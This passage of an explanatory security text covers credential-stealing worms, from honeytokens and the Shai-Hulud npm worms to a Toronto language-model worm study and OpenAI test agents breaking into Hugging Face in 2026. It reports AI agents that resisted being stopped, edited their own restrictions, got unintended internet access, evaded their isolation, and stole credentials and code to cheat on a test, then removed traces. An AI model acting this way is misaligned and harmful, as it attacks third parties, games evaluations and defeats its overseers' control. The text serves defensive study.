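The protections described so far try to leave a worm with nothing useful to steal. Defenders can also plant decoy credentials, often called honeytokens, which are logins that no person or program has any reason to use. They put these where a thief would look, such as in a machine's memory or among the passwords saved in a browser, and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with them. The decoy account needs no access rights, because even a failed login sets off the alarm.

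An attacker's use of a stolen login is hard to spot because the owner uses it too. A decoy login has no normal use, so false alarms should be rare, although a curious employee or a security scan could cause one.

Suppose one machine in ten holds a decoy login, and a worm tries every login it finds. The chance that it has found no decoy after infecting k machines is 0.9ᵏ, so the chance of an alarm is 65% after 10 machines, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44. A worm that infects thousands of machines would almost certainly set off an alarm while the outbreak was still small.

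How well decoy logins work depends on how the worm chooses which logins to use. Olympic Destroyer collected every login it could and passed the list on, so a single decoy could have set off alarms from many machines. According to Microsoft, NotPetya used only accounts with an active session, so it would have missed a decoy that was only stored on the machine, such as one saved in a browser.

If each machine holds a different decoy login, an alarm shows which machine that decoy came from, and so which real logins the worm probably stole at the same time. Defenders can then cancel those logins without guessing which accounts the worm is using. Against a worm as fast as NotPetya, software would have to do this automatically, or at least disconnect the infected machines until somebody could look at them.

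A careful human intruder may notice that an account has never logged in anywhere and avoid using it, but a scripted worm can check for this only if its author programmed it to.

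## Shai-Hulud: a worm that spreads with publishing tokens

A stolen Windows login rarely works outside the organisation it came from. In September 2025, a worm began spreading between organisations by stealing the tokens programmers use to publish software. A token is a string that grants a person or program access without a password. The worm posted its victims' secrets online under the name Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and researchers have since used that name for the worm and its descendants.

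### What a publishing token opens

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They rely on packages, ready-made code that other people maintain, which they download from an online registry. The largest is npm, the registry for JavaScript. GitHub, which runs npm, says people publish over 30,000 packages there every day.

npm is also the name of the tool that installs the packages. Many packages need other packages, so a programmer who asks for one may receive dozens. A package can also include a script that runs as part of the installation. The same tool runs on build machines, which assemble and test a program automatically, often every time somebody changes its code.

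A package's maintainer has to prove their identity to the registry to release a new version. Many projects publish from a build machine, where nobody is present to type a password, so they store a token there. Anyone who copies the token can publish new versions of every package it covers. Projects that accept the latest version automatically will then install the thief's code.

Like NotPetya, Shai-Hulud arrived in software updates, but it could compromise other software publishers by itself. NotPetya's makers had to break into the software company themselves, and the worm could not repeat that step elsewhere.

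### The September 2025 worm

When somebody installed an infected package, its script searched the machine for secrets, including npm tokens, GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services. If it found an npm token, it logged in to the registry as the token's owner, added itself to the owner's other packages and published them as new versions. Those versions ran the same script on the machine of anyone who installed them.

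Earlier worms also stole credentials, but they used them to log in to other machines. Shai-Hulud didn't have to connect to its next victim, because the victim downloaded it, so firewalls that block incoming connections didn't stop it. The worm also didn't need an unpatched flaw on the victim's machine, because the install script it used was a normal feature of npm. Keeping packages up to date could even make matters worse, because the infected version was published as an update.

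Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025) that the first infected package appeared on 14 September at about 17:58 UTC. With each token, the worm altered the 20 most popular packages that the token could publish. Two days later, 187 infected packages had been counted, including at least 25 from the security company CrowdStrike. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the total at over 500. Like the Morris worm, Shai-Hulud ran only on some systems, and it deliberately skipped Windows.

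Nobody has established how the attackers got the first token. Unit 42 (2025), the research team at Palo Alto Networks, suspects a phishing campaign that asked npm users to update their login settings. The team also thinks, with moderate confidence, that a language model helped write part of the code, but the worm itself followed fixed rules.

Two other attacks from those weeks are easy to confuse with this one. In late August, attackers added malware to nx, a programming tool with as many as six million downloads a week. The malware stole tokens but did not spread by itself. In September, other attackers phished maintainers and altered at least two dozen packages to steal cryptocurrency payments. Both were ordinary package compromises, in which people chose and altered each package.

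### Counting the November wave

On 24 November 2025, a second version began to spread. It could infect up to 100 packages per token, and its script ran before installation instead of after. If it found no way to publish itself or send out stolen data, it tried to delete the user's files.

Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) lists 796 infected packages and 1,092 infected versions. Together, the packages had over 20 million downloads a week.

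The worm posted stolen data on GitHub in new public repositories, which are online folders for code. Datadog found over 14,000 of these repositories by 25 November, Unit 42 found over 25,000 across about 350 users, and the cloud security company Wiz collected over 30,000. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because a build machine could post the same data many times, and if the worm found no GitHub login on a machine, it used one stolen from an earlier victim. One company's secrets could therefore appear under a stranger's account, where the company would not think to look.

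Estimates of the number of exposed secrets vary even more. Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025) gives over 14,000 in its headline and over 33,000 further down. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reports up to 400,000 unique strings that looked like secrets, but the worm had verified only about 10,000 of them (2.5%). More than half of the verified secrets were short-lived tokens, nearly all of which had expired by 1 December, but hundreds of the rest still worked. Wiz also found that over 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid a week after the outbreak, which is probably the most useful number for judging the danger.

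Only 23% of the infections Wiz could classify were on programmers' own machines. Most of the others were on build machines, which install packages all day unattended and often hold a publishing token.

### One token at Postman

Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* describes how the worm spread through the packages of Postman, which makes tools for programmers. At 21:00 Pacific time on 23 November, one of Postman's automated builds installed infected packages from another project, AsyncAPI. The build had access to an npm publishing token for a number of Postman's packages. Seventeen of them still accepted a token without a second proof of identity from a person. Within fifteen minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each of the seventeen.

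Staff began investigating about three hours later, and at 00:31 they revoked every token belonging to the account. That prevented further releases, but the worm had finished publishing hours earlier. Postman could remove 13 of the packages itself. npm's rules didn't let it withdraw the remaining four because other packages depended on them, so npm's support staff removed those at 07:56. Chehab writes that the infected packages were available for about six hours, but the times in the same write-up suggest more than ten.

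According to Wiz, one of the Postman packages caused the most infections in the wave. That package and one from AsyncAPI accounted for over 60% of the infections.

### Who can pass the worm on

Shai-Hulud depends on maintainers with usable publishing tokens and users who install their packages, rather than on vulnerable machines. The worm can steal secrets from a user without a token, but it can't spread from that user through npm. A maintainer's token spreads the worm only if others install the infected packages before someone removes them.

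Suppose a stolen token covers 20 packages and people install each of them 150 times an hour, which is close to the average download rate for the packages in the November wave. If the infected versions stay up for six hours, people install them 18,000 times. If one in 5,000 of those installations is on a machine with a usable token for other packages, the worm gains 3.6 new tokens from the first one, and the outbreak grows.

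| Time until removal | One install in 5,000 exposes a token | One in 20,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3.6 new tokens | 0.9 |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The outbreak tends to die out when each stolen token leads to the theft of fewer than one new token on average, as in Kermack and McKendrick's model. Owners can lower that average below one by removing infected packages sooner or by leaving fewer tokens on machines that install packages. The shares in the table are invented, and real downloads include repeats and older versions. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the worm spreads. One very popular package can restart an outbreak that was dying out.

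### Why the waves ended and new ones followed

npm gave defenders an advantage that they lacked against NotPetya. Every infected release had to pass through one registry, so GitHub could act for everyone at once. In September it removed over 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). By 16 September, Eriksen had seen no newly infected packages for about six hours, though he warned that one accidental infection could restart the spread.

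In November, Datadog saw the last infected release at 18:00 UTC on the first day and thought npm might have begun blocking such releases. But new infections continued. Wiz was still finding new repositories of stolen data six days later, and over 200 appeared in about 12 hours on 1 December. Companies often keep their own copies of packages, which npm can't delete, and some of the late infections may have come from these. CISA had advised organisations in September to search such copies.

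Mistakes in the worms limited the theft but did not stop them from publishing more packages. In September, the web address that collected stolen data stopped working because it received too much traffic. The November version had an apparent bug that left its file of cloud secrets empty.

Removing packages also left attackers with the tokens they had already copied. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains that attackers can save some of these tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. Each wave of Shai-Hulud could add to its makers' stock of logins, whereas an exploit worm has fewer machines to infect after each outbreak because people patch them.

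IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) relays a warning from Sygnia, a company that helps victims of attacks, that a rebuilt machine could install the worm again. This could happen because some victims used their own infected packages internally.

### The new publishing rules

Nicholas Weaver, who had studied Code Red, told Krebs on Security that registries should require a person to approve every release using a phishing-resistant login method. GitHub has partly adopted this approach.

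GitHub's September 2025 plan would leave three ways to publish to npm. A maintainer could publish from their own computer with a second proof of identity, use a token that expires after seven days, or use trusted publishing. With trusted publishing, the registry recognises a project's automated release process and grants it temporary permission, so the project doesn't have to store a long-lived token. GitHub also planned to abolish npm's older "classic" tokens. Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) gives 9 December 2025 as the deadline for revoking them.

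GitHub (2026) lists further changes.

| Change | Date | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing, which holds a release until a person approves it (optional) | May 2026 | Publishing with a stolen token alone |
| A 72-hour block on publishing after certain changes to high-impact accounts | June 2026 | Using a hijacked account before its owner notices |
| Install scripts off by default in npm version 12 | Announced June 2026 | Running as soon as a package arrives |
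| A three-day wait before GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, proposes a new version | July 2026 | Reaching many users before anyone detects the malware |

The three-day wait conflicts with the usual advice to install updates quickly. GitHub exempted security updates, so fixes for known flaws still go out immediately.

Short-lived tokens should help most against later waves, because a saved token soon expires. They help much less during an outbreak. At Postman, the worm needed a token for only fifteen minutes, so one that expired after seven days would have worked just as well.

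### The 2026 variants

Self-spreading attacks continued in 2026 alongside ordinary ones. In March, BeyondMachines (2026) described CanisterWorm, which republished packages with stolen npm tokens. A later version collected the tokens itself. The same month, attackers compromised the npm package axios, but they published the infected versions by hand. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software builds, says they used a stolen classic token, although those were due to be revoked three months earlier. Either some classic tokens were still working or StepSecurity used the term loosely.

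A variant called Mini Shai-Hulud began in April with packages related to the software company SAP. On 11 May it hit TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites, where attackers published 84 infected versions of 42 packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026). A week later, there were five attacks on software development within 48 hours. *5 Supply Chain Attacks in 48 Hours* (Kurmi, 2026) describes one of them as a self-spreading npm worm. In another, attackers breached GitHub through a malicious add-on for a code editor.

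ChainDrop, on 4 August, was the largest outbreak of the year that investigators have counted in detail. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) identifies it as a heavily altered descendant of the November worm and counts 444 packages and 2,212 versions infected in under four hours. One of the packages, keyv, has over 150 million downloads a week.

| Self-spreading outbreak | Infected packages | Infected versions |
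|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 500 | no total published by CISA |
| November 2025 | 796 | 1,092 |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | over 160 | hundreds |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | 444 | 2,212 |

The May figure comes from Aikido, as cited in Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware* (2026). For ChainDrop, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government notice published two days later, gives only "over 1,300" infected versions. The two counts are probably based on different lists. Unit 42 (2026) also found 453 public repositories that matched the way ChainDrop posted stolen data, far fewer than in November. ChainDrop could also send encrypted data straight to its operators, so the lower number doesn't show that it stole less.

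Smaller cases followed. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, Aikido found an already documented version of the worm in four new npm releases. npm's scanning had evidently failed to block even code that researchers already knew.

In October, attackers compromised tensorlake, a package for building AI applications. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports one malicious version, which is no longer available on npm. The code was designed to spread by republishing a victim's other packages, but it isn't clear whether it infected any.

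### Whether the rules worked

Some of the 2026 attacks got past the new protections. TanStack had switched to trusted publishing, had no long-lived npm token to steal and required two-factor authentication from every maintainer, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The attackers still got TanStack's own release process to publish their code. The projects' own release processes also published the first 11 packages in the ChainDrop outbreak and the infected version of tensorlake.

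These releases could carry valid provenance, a signed record of the source code and process that produced a package. A missing record had been a warning sign in the axios attack, but in ChainDrop the record was correct, because the project itself had built the package from code that an attacker had added. Unit 42 therefore warns that valid provenance doesn't mean a package is clean.

Trusted publishing is still useful. Nearly a year after GitHub's first plan, ChainDrop still spread mainly through stolen credentials. After the first 11 packages, it infected the other 433, almost 98% of the total, with credentials harvested from earlier victims. Some of these may have been short-lived, because ChainDrop could also take temporary credentials from running builds.

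Staged publishing addresses both problems, because neither a stolen token nor a hijacked release process can approve a release. But it is optional, and a maintainer who approves releases carelessly could still let the worm through. Turning off install scripts should also slow these worms, although ChainDrop could start in other ways, and some packages don't work without their scripts.

Responding quickly remains difficult even with a central registry. Attackers published the infected keyv at 09:35 UTC, the first public warning came at 10:17, and npm began removing packages at 10:39. ChainDrop was still infecting new packages at 13:20.

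Revoking stolen tokens has also become harder, because some variants include a program that checks whether a stolen GitHub token still works and can run destructive code once the owner revokes it. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, told ChainDrop victims not to start by revoking the token, although that is normally the right first step. Likhith also advises removing the checking program first. Unit 42 found the program's installer in its sample of ChainDrop, but nothing in the code started the installer, so not every victim was at risk from it.

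Waiting to revoke a token, or overlooking one, gives attackers longer to use it. After the May attacks, the software company Grafana replaced its tokens but missed one, and attackers used it to copy private code, Gridinsoft reports. Victims therefore need to clean or disconnect infected machines quickly and then revoke every credential those machines held. The same trap appeared in November 2026 in a package for Ruby, another programming language with its own registry. Pandya (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials*, found that the package ran a credential-stealing worm during installation and could wipe files when the victim revoked a stolen GitHub token.

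## The Toronto worm: a language model choosing its own way in

Every worm described so far followed steps its author had fixed in advance. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere published tests of a worm that worked out its own way into each machine (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). It ran on a reasoning agent, a language model that has tools and chooses its own steps toward a goal based on what it observes. The tests took place in a closed laboratory network, where the worm could use both exploits and stolen logins.

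The worm used a language model from 2025 that anyone could download. The model was small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models. A worm like this can run its model on machines it has taken over, so no AI company can cut off its access to the model.

### Fifteen runs on 33 machines

The network imitated a small company's, with 25 Linux machines, four Windows machines and four simpler devices, such as a printer and a camera. The researchers gave every machine at least one weakness. Some were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited. Others were setup mistakes, such as a default password, a service that required no login, or a password reused elsewhere.

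The worm started on one extra machine with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses. It examined a target, identified possible weaknesses, tried to get in and gain administrator rights, and then installed a copy of itself that did the same. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, with no human input.

| Average per run | Machines | Share of all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
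| Administrator rights gained | 23.1 | 70% |
| Copy of the worm started | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, and Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, likewise reported nearly three-quarters of the machines. But 73.8% is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The Hacker News came closer by describing the figure as a share of the machines the worm had actively targeted.

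The averages also hide a wide spread. Diagrams of the individual runs show between 12 and 27 machines taken over.

Most attempts failed. The agent identified the right weakness in 785 of 954 attempts and gained administrator rights in 346 of those 785, or 44%. In about two thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable method but written faulty attack code. Repeated attacks made up for this, because after one copy of the worm failed on a machine, another could attack it later with a different plan, whereas a scripted worm with the wrong exploit fails every time.

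WannaCry would have done badly in this network, because the researchers planted the flaw it needed on only one machine. The Toronto worm was far more versatile but not especially reliable with any one exploit. It took over the machine with that flaw in eight of the 15 runs.

It could also use flaws published after the model's training data ended. Three machines had such flaws, published in April and May 2026. With public descriptions of them to read, the agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

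### Copies that shared what they stole

The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* explains that each machine the worm broke into could reveal passwords for other machines. The worm's copies put the logins they found in a shared store, so one copy could use a password that another had stolen moments earlier. By contrast, each copy of Olympic Destroyer kept its own list.

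Sharing could be especially useful in a network that blocks some connections. One copy might find the password for a server it can't connect to, then share it with another copy that can. The Toronto tests didn't show how much this helps, because every machine in the network could connect to every other.

The researchers published a diagram of one attack on a Linux machine with a network monitoring tool. The agent first tried 260 logins it had already collected, but none worked. It then got in through a flaw in the monitoring tool and found weakly encrypted passwords for three other machines. It considered decrypting them, but instead got administrator rights through a badly protected backup script and did not decrypt the passwords during that attack.

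Trying 260 logins on one machine required little judgement. Olympic Destroyer used its logins in much the same way, and an ordinary script could have done so too. The agent's judgement was more useful afterwards, when it had to find another way in.

This systematic reuse of credentials is also easy to notice. One decoy among the 260 credentials would have set off an alarm, and so might the long run of failed logins. Guan and colleagues list such reuse among the signs that could give the worm away. But they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and one built to avoid detection might try only the logins most likely to work.

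### Why the credential results look weak

The researchers divided the 33 machines into five groups by the main kind of attack each one required. In the table, "recognised" is how often the agent identified the weakness, and "used" is how often it then gained administrator rights.

| Main kind of attack | Machines | Recognised | Used, once recognised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising an ordinary user's rights on Linux | 4 | 94.1% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
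| Exploiting a network service | 10 | 87.1% | 63.1% | 55.2% |
| Exploiting a website or web application | 14 | 73.5% | 48.5% | 39.1% |
| Using a credential | 2 | 81.2% | 34.4% | 27.9% |
| Raising an ordinary user's rights on Windows | 3 | 76.5% | 33.7% | 24.8% |

The agent was good at recognising that a login might open a machine, but it succeeded only about a third of the time after that. Guan and colleagues call credential attacks hit-or-miss because success depends on whether the worm has already found the right login, usually on another machine. Exploits are different because an agent can correct code that fails and try again, whereas it can't work out a strong password that it hasn't found.

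The explanation is plausible, but the 34% figure is weak evidence that credentials were less useful than exploits. It comes from only two machines, where the worm succeeded in 20 of 78 attempts. One ran Windows, which the model generally handled badly.

The comparison with the top row is also misleading. That row is the most successful group in the table, but the list of planted weaknesses shows that all four of its machines needed a login too. The worm had to find the login on another machine for three of them, and the researchers supplied it for the fourth. After logging in as an ordinary user, the worm used a flaw or a setup mistake to become an administrator.

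The worm compromised one of those three machines, called fornax, in all 15 runs and needed only 17 attempts. The researchers don't explain why fornax's login was so much easier to get than those for the two machines in the credential group. Perhaps the worm found that login early, or in several places.

### How much of the spread needed a stolen login

The table below uses the same list to make a rough estimate. It groups the machines by the first step of the route the researchers had planned and adds up how often the worm took over each kind. A setup mistake made one machine impossible to take over in ten of the runs, so the last column leaves those ten out.

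| Planned first step | Machines | Takeovers in 15 runs | Share of takeovers | Share of chances taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A login found on another machine | 5 | 58 | 17% | 77% |
| A low-level login, in at least two cases supplied by the researchers | 3 | 28 | 8% | 62% |
| A default, weak or built-in password or key | 3 | 35 | 10% | 78% |
| A software flaw, or a service that failed to check who was connecting | 22 | 216 | 64% | 68% |

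Stolen logins therefore account for about one takeover in six, and logins of any kind for a little over a third. Three machines in the last row also needed a reused login for their second step, which adds another 16 takeovers. (The total here is 337, slightly below the 346 successful attempts that the researchers report elsewhere.)

The worm compromised machines that required a stolen login in 77% of its opportunities, compared with 68% for all other machines. Over a week, having to find a login first evidently didn't hinder it much. A login that no copy has found on the first day may be in the shared store by the fourth, and any copy can then go back and use it.

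In the diagrams of the 15 runs, 57 of the 334 takeovers, again 17%, were of machines that needed a stolen login. Each machine taken over is labelled with a weakness, and its label is the same in every run. Only 20 of the 334 labels, or 6%, are for credential reuse, because three of the five machines that needed a stolen login are labelled with the flaw that the worm used after logging in.

The labels never change, so they probably come from the list of planted weaknesses, not from records of what the worm did. Neither count shows whether the worm sometimes used a stolen login on a machine with a different planted weakness. The shared store made that possible, so the true share could be higher than 17%. It could also be lower if the worm found unplanned ways into the five login machines.

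Patching would have helped, but not enough to stop the worm. The planned routes to 15 of the 33 machines included a published software flaw in either the first or second step. Patching these flaws would have forced the worm to find another route to those 15 machines, but the planned routes to the other 18 would still have worked. Those 18 machines account for 178 of the 337 takeovers, or 53%.

However, only two of the 18 machines, one running Linux and one running Windows, were set up for the worm to take over using stolen logins alone. Most of the rest had faulty web applications or careless settings. NotPetya got past patching because it could steal logins, while the Toronto worm did so mainly because it could exploit many kinds of weakness, including stolen logins.

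The Toronto worm also combined logins with exploits. On two of the three machines with newly published flaws, it had to log in as an ordinary user before it could use the flaw to become an administrator, whereas NotPetya could use its exploit first. The worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. A patch would have blocked that route to administrator rights, but the worm could still have got in with the stolen login. Guan and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly need administrator rights to copy itself.

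### The run with the administrators' passwords

None of the 15 runs included anything like the domain administrator's login at Maersk, but one extra run did because the researchers had mistakenly packaged a settings file with the worm. The file contained the logins they used to manage all the machines in the test network. The agent found these logins and shared them with the other copies, and the worm began spreading much faster.

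After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one. That copy still had the logins, and the worm spread rapidly through the network again. The researchers left this run out of their averages.

This was only one run, and the agent didn't have to steal the logins. But it was the closest the experiment came to a NotPetya outbreak, and it suggests that a worm's speed can depend more on its access to powerful logins than on its skill at writing exploits. Once the agent had a valid administrator login for every machine, it had much less to work out.

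The second outbreak also shows why cleaning machines isn't enough. The logins still worked, so a single surviving copy could use them again on every machine. The researchers would have had to change the passwords as well, and even then the agent could have gone back to its other methods.

In two other cases, the agent set up its copy to restart automatically if anyone stopped it, without being told to. It also edited its own code several times to get around restrictions, including a list of machines it was not supposed to attack. The researchers had placed the main safeguards outside the machines the worm could control, and it never left the test network.

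### Why growth still slowed

The worm spread at a fairly steady rate at first, infecting roughly three machines a day and reaching half the network in about five days. By the end of the week, it had slowed to about two a day.

The worm's initial growth differed from Code Red's, which sped up as each infected machine began infecting others. The researchers don't explain the difference, but the worm's need for computing power may be the reason. Each target required hundreds of requests to the language model, and each run could make only about ten requests at a time. A new copy therefore gave the worm another machine to attack from but didn't let it attack many more targets at once.

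The worm slowed down later partly because it was running out of machines, as there were only 33 to take over. Because the agent could use many weaknesses, it could reach more machines than a worm that relies on one particular flaw, but it was still limited to machines with a weakness it could use.

The remaining machines were also the hardest to take over. Five of them, all running web applications, accounted for 271 (27%) of the 996 attempts that the researchers list by machine, but those attempts yielded only 15 takeovers. The worm took over the easier machines first, so each further machine took more work, whereas in the simple epidemic model every vulnerable machine is equally easy to infect.

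This also affected how many logins the worm could get. The researchers had stored passwords for other machines on three of the web servers, two of which were among the five hardest to break into. The worm gained full control of one in only four of the runs and of the other in only one. It may have read some of the passwords without full control, but these servers show how needing a working exploit can hold up an attack that depends on credentials.

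The Toronto worm spread far more slowly than NotPetya, which took over thousands of machines within minutes. Defenders would have had time to find the infected machines, cut them off and change the stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as models and processors become faster. The run with the leaked passwords showed that it can also shrink if the worm finds a powerful login.

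### What the test network made easier

The test network was far easier to attack than a well-run company's. None of its 33 machines ran antivirus or other software that could detect or stop an attack. In a real network, the worm would also have to search for weak machines among many secure ones and would waste time on targets it could never break into.

The network also had no segmentation to separate the machines from one another. In answers to questions about the work, Guan and colleagues write that even basic segmentation would substantially limit the worm's reach.

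Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, told Goldman that monitoring, login checks and other everyday obstacles in real companies could change the results dramatically. O'Reilly added that a worm with its own model has to move very large files between machines. Defenders could notice those transfers, although smaller models would make them less obvious.

The main runs didn't fully test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. To run several experiments at once, the researchers let the copies use a shared group of GPUs outside the simulated company. In separate tests, the worm set up its model on a new machine and started a copy there in 22 of 32 attempts, but the researchers had given it administrator logins for those machines. So the worm can probably sustain itself where there are enough suitable GPUs, though perhaps more slowly than in the main runs.

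The experiment is still important. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, considered it a bigger development than Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, because the worm needed only a freely available model. He advised fixing software, which would close many of the worm's routes but not those that rely on reused passwords. The University of Toronto also recommends strong passwords and multifactor authentication, and The Hacker News advises changing any credentials that were on a machine the worm may have entered.

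*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later study of attacks involving AI agents, treats the Toronto results as better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It lists segmenting networks, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching as measures that still interrupt the spread. A company would probably need several of these at once against this worm, because the agent can switch to another method of attack when one stops working.

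The researchers chose the weaknesses themselves, which is the study's most serious limitation on the question of credentials. They picked from standard lists of common flaws and attack methods to cover many types, not to match how often each occurs in a typical company. If they had made ten machines depend on stolen logins instead of five, a larger share of the takeovers would almost certainly have used stolen logins.

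They also gave the worm little opportunity to build long chains of stolen logins. Their list of machines includes no domain controller, and in the main runs the worm found no login that gave access to the whole network. In a network like the one Powell mapped, the same agent might have relied on credentials much more, because one administrator's session could have replaced hundreds of separate attacks.

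## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The Toronto worm never left its closed network, but in July 2026, the month after its publication, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents started without a login to Hugging Face's internal systems. They found ordinary users' credentials publicly exposed, exploited newly discovered flaws to steal the company's own credentials, and used those to move between its internal systems.

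OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test without the safeguards that normally block such work, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. During the tests, the agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended to give them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

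Several agents then guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. Hugging Face described the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. Nobody directed the individual steps, unlike in attacks where people choose the targets and assign agents to them.

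### Credentials that were already public

On 9 July, the agents found a leaked login in a public archive of pasted text. The login belonged to a user of an online storage service that OpenAI doesn't name. Within 45 minutes the agents were uploading files to the account, and they kept attack tools and stolen credentials there until 13 July.

The next morning, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the site. It checked that they allowed changes to the owners' accounts, then posted them on a message board the agents had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but agents in later tests could pick up the tokens from the board, much as copies of the Toronto worm took logins from their shared store.

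Tokens usually become public when somebody accidentally publishes a file that contains one. A simple script can search public files for strings that look like tokens, so finding these 14 probably took little judgement, but working out that they could help with an unrelated test took more.

The agents had used exposed credentials before. In May, during a training exercise, an agent tried to find a missing file by using a Hugging Face token that was already public. Later that month, other agents found six such tokens and used them to create an online folder. OpenAI found no evidence that the second episode was connected to the July intrusion.

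Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count in late July, the agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. Delinea argues that old leaks have become more dangerous because agents can check them all. Delinea sells software for managing credentials, so it has a reason to stress this, but the argument is plausible because agents turned to exposed credentials several times in about two months, on different tasks, without anyone suggesting it. But these cases don't show how often such credentials would give access to anything valuable.

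The 14 tokens themselves gave only limited access. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a dataset, so a token gave the agents little that a new account wouldn't, apart from its owner's private files. But a leaked token also let them skip signing up, which can be hard for a program. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public evidence, found that agents tried to build programs to solve the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups.

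### From a user account to the company's own keys

Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload in workers, which are isolated software environments on its production machines. The agents found a flaw that made a worker return its own settings, including credentials, when it processed a specially made dataset. They obtained the first production credentials at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, 19 hours after finding the user tokens. An agent posted these credentials on the message board 26 minutes later.

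A second flaw let the agents run commands on a worker. OpenAI puts the first such command at 16:07 that day. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, puts a step that seems to have required such a command at 10:10, so the agents may have started about six hours earlier than OpenAI reports. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers.

Each worker held a token that identified it to the software managing its cluster, a group of machines that a company runs as a single system. An agent used this kind of access to obtain more powerful tokens and took full control of at least one of the machines the workers ran on. Six minutes later, according to Delinea, it logged in to an internal database with a password it had found in a worker's settings.

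That evening the agents read a collection of production secrets, including a key to Hugging Face's virtual private network and a credential for an internal system that gave access to many clusters. The clusters shared that credential, and Hugging Face had given it full administrator rights, so it was much like the domain administrator's login at Maersk. Delinea reports that the agents gained administrator access to two clusters within one second and reached most of the other clusters that accepted the credential.

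OpenAI describes a narrower result. It reports administrator-level access to one cluster, at first only to read its inventory, and the creation of a powerful new process in another. The two companies may be counting different things, since an agent can have the rights to control a cluster without using them. Hugging Face could see its own clusters' records, so its broader account is probably the better guide to what the agents could have reached.

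The agents used the network key to reach the company's source code and downloaded four private repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but nothing reached production. Swarm traces adds that the agents searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their test.

The agents also stole a signing key, which Hugging Face uses to make tokens that its systems accept. An agent with the key could make valid tokens whenever it needed them. Delinea writes that Hugging Face had seen these forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI's later report contradicts this, describing an agent that used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file contained material from CyberGym, another security test. Hugging Face did find that the agents had accessed five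 customers' datasets, all apparently related to the tests.

By OpenAI's timings, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from the first command on one worker to administrator access on several clusters. NotPetya spread through Maersk faster, but OpenAI's agents had to work out their own route.

### What 17,600 actions and 136 keys mean

Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions, according to the replay page *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day.

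| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside OpenAI |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into clusters and the internal network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and removing traces |

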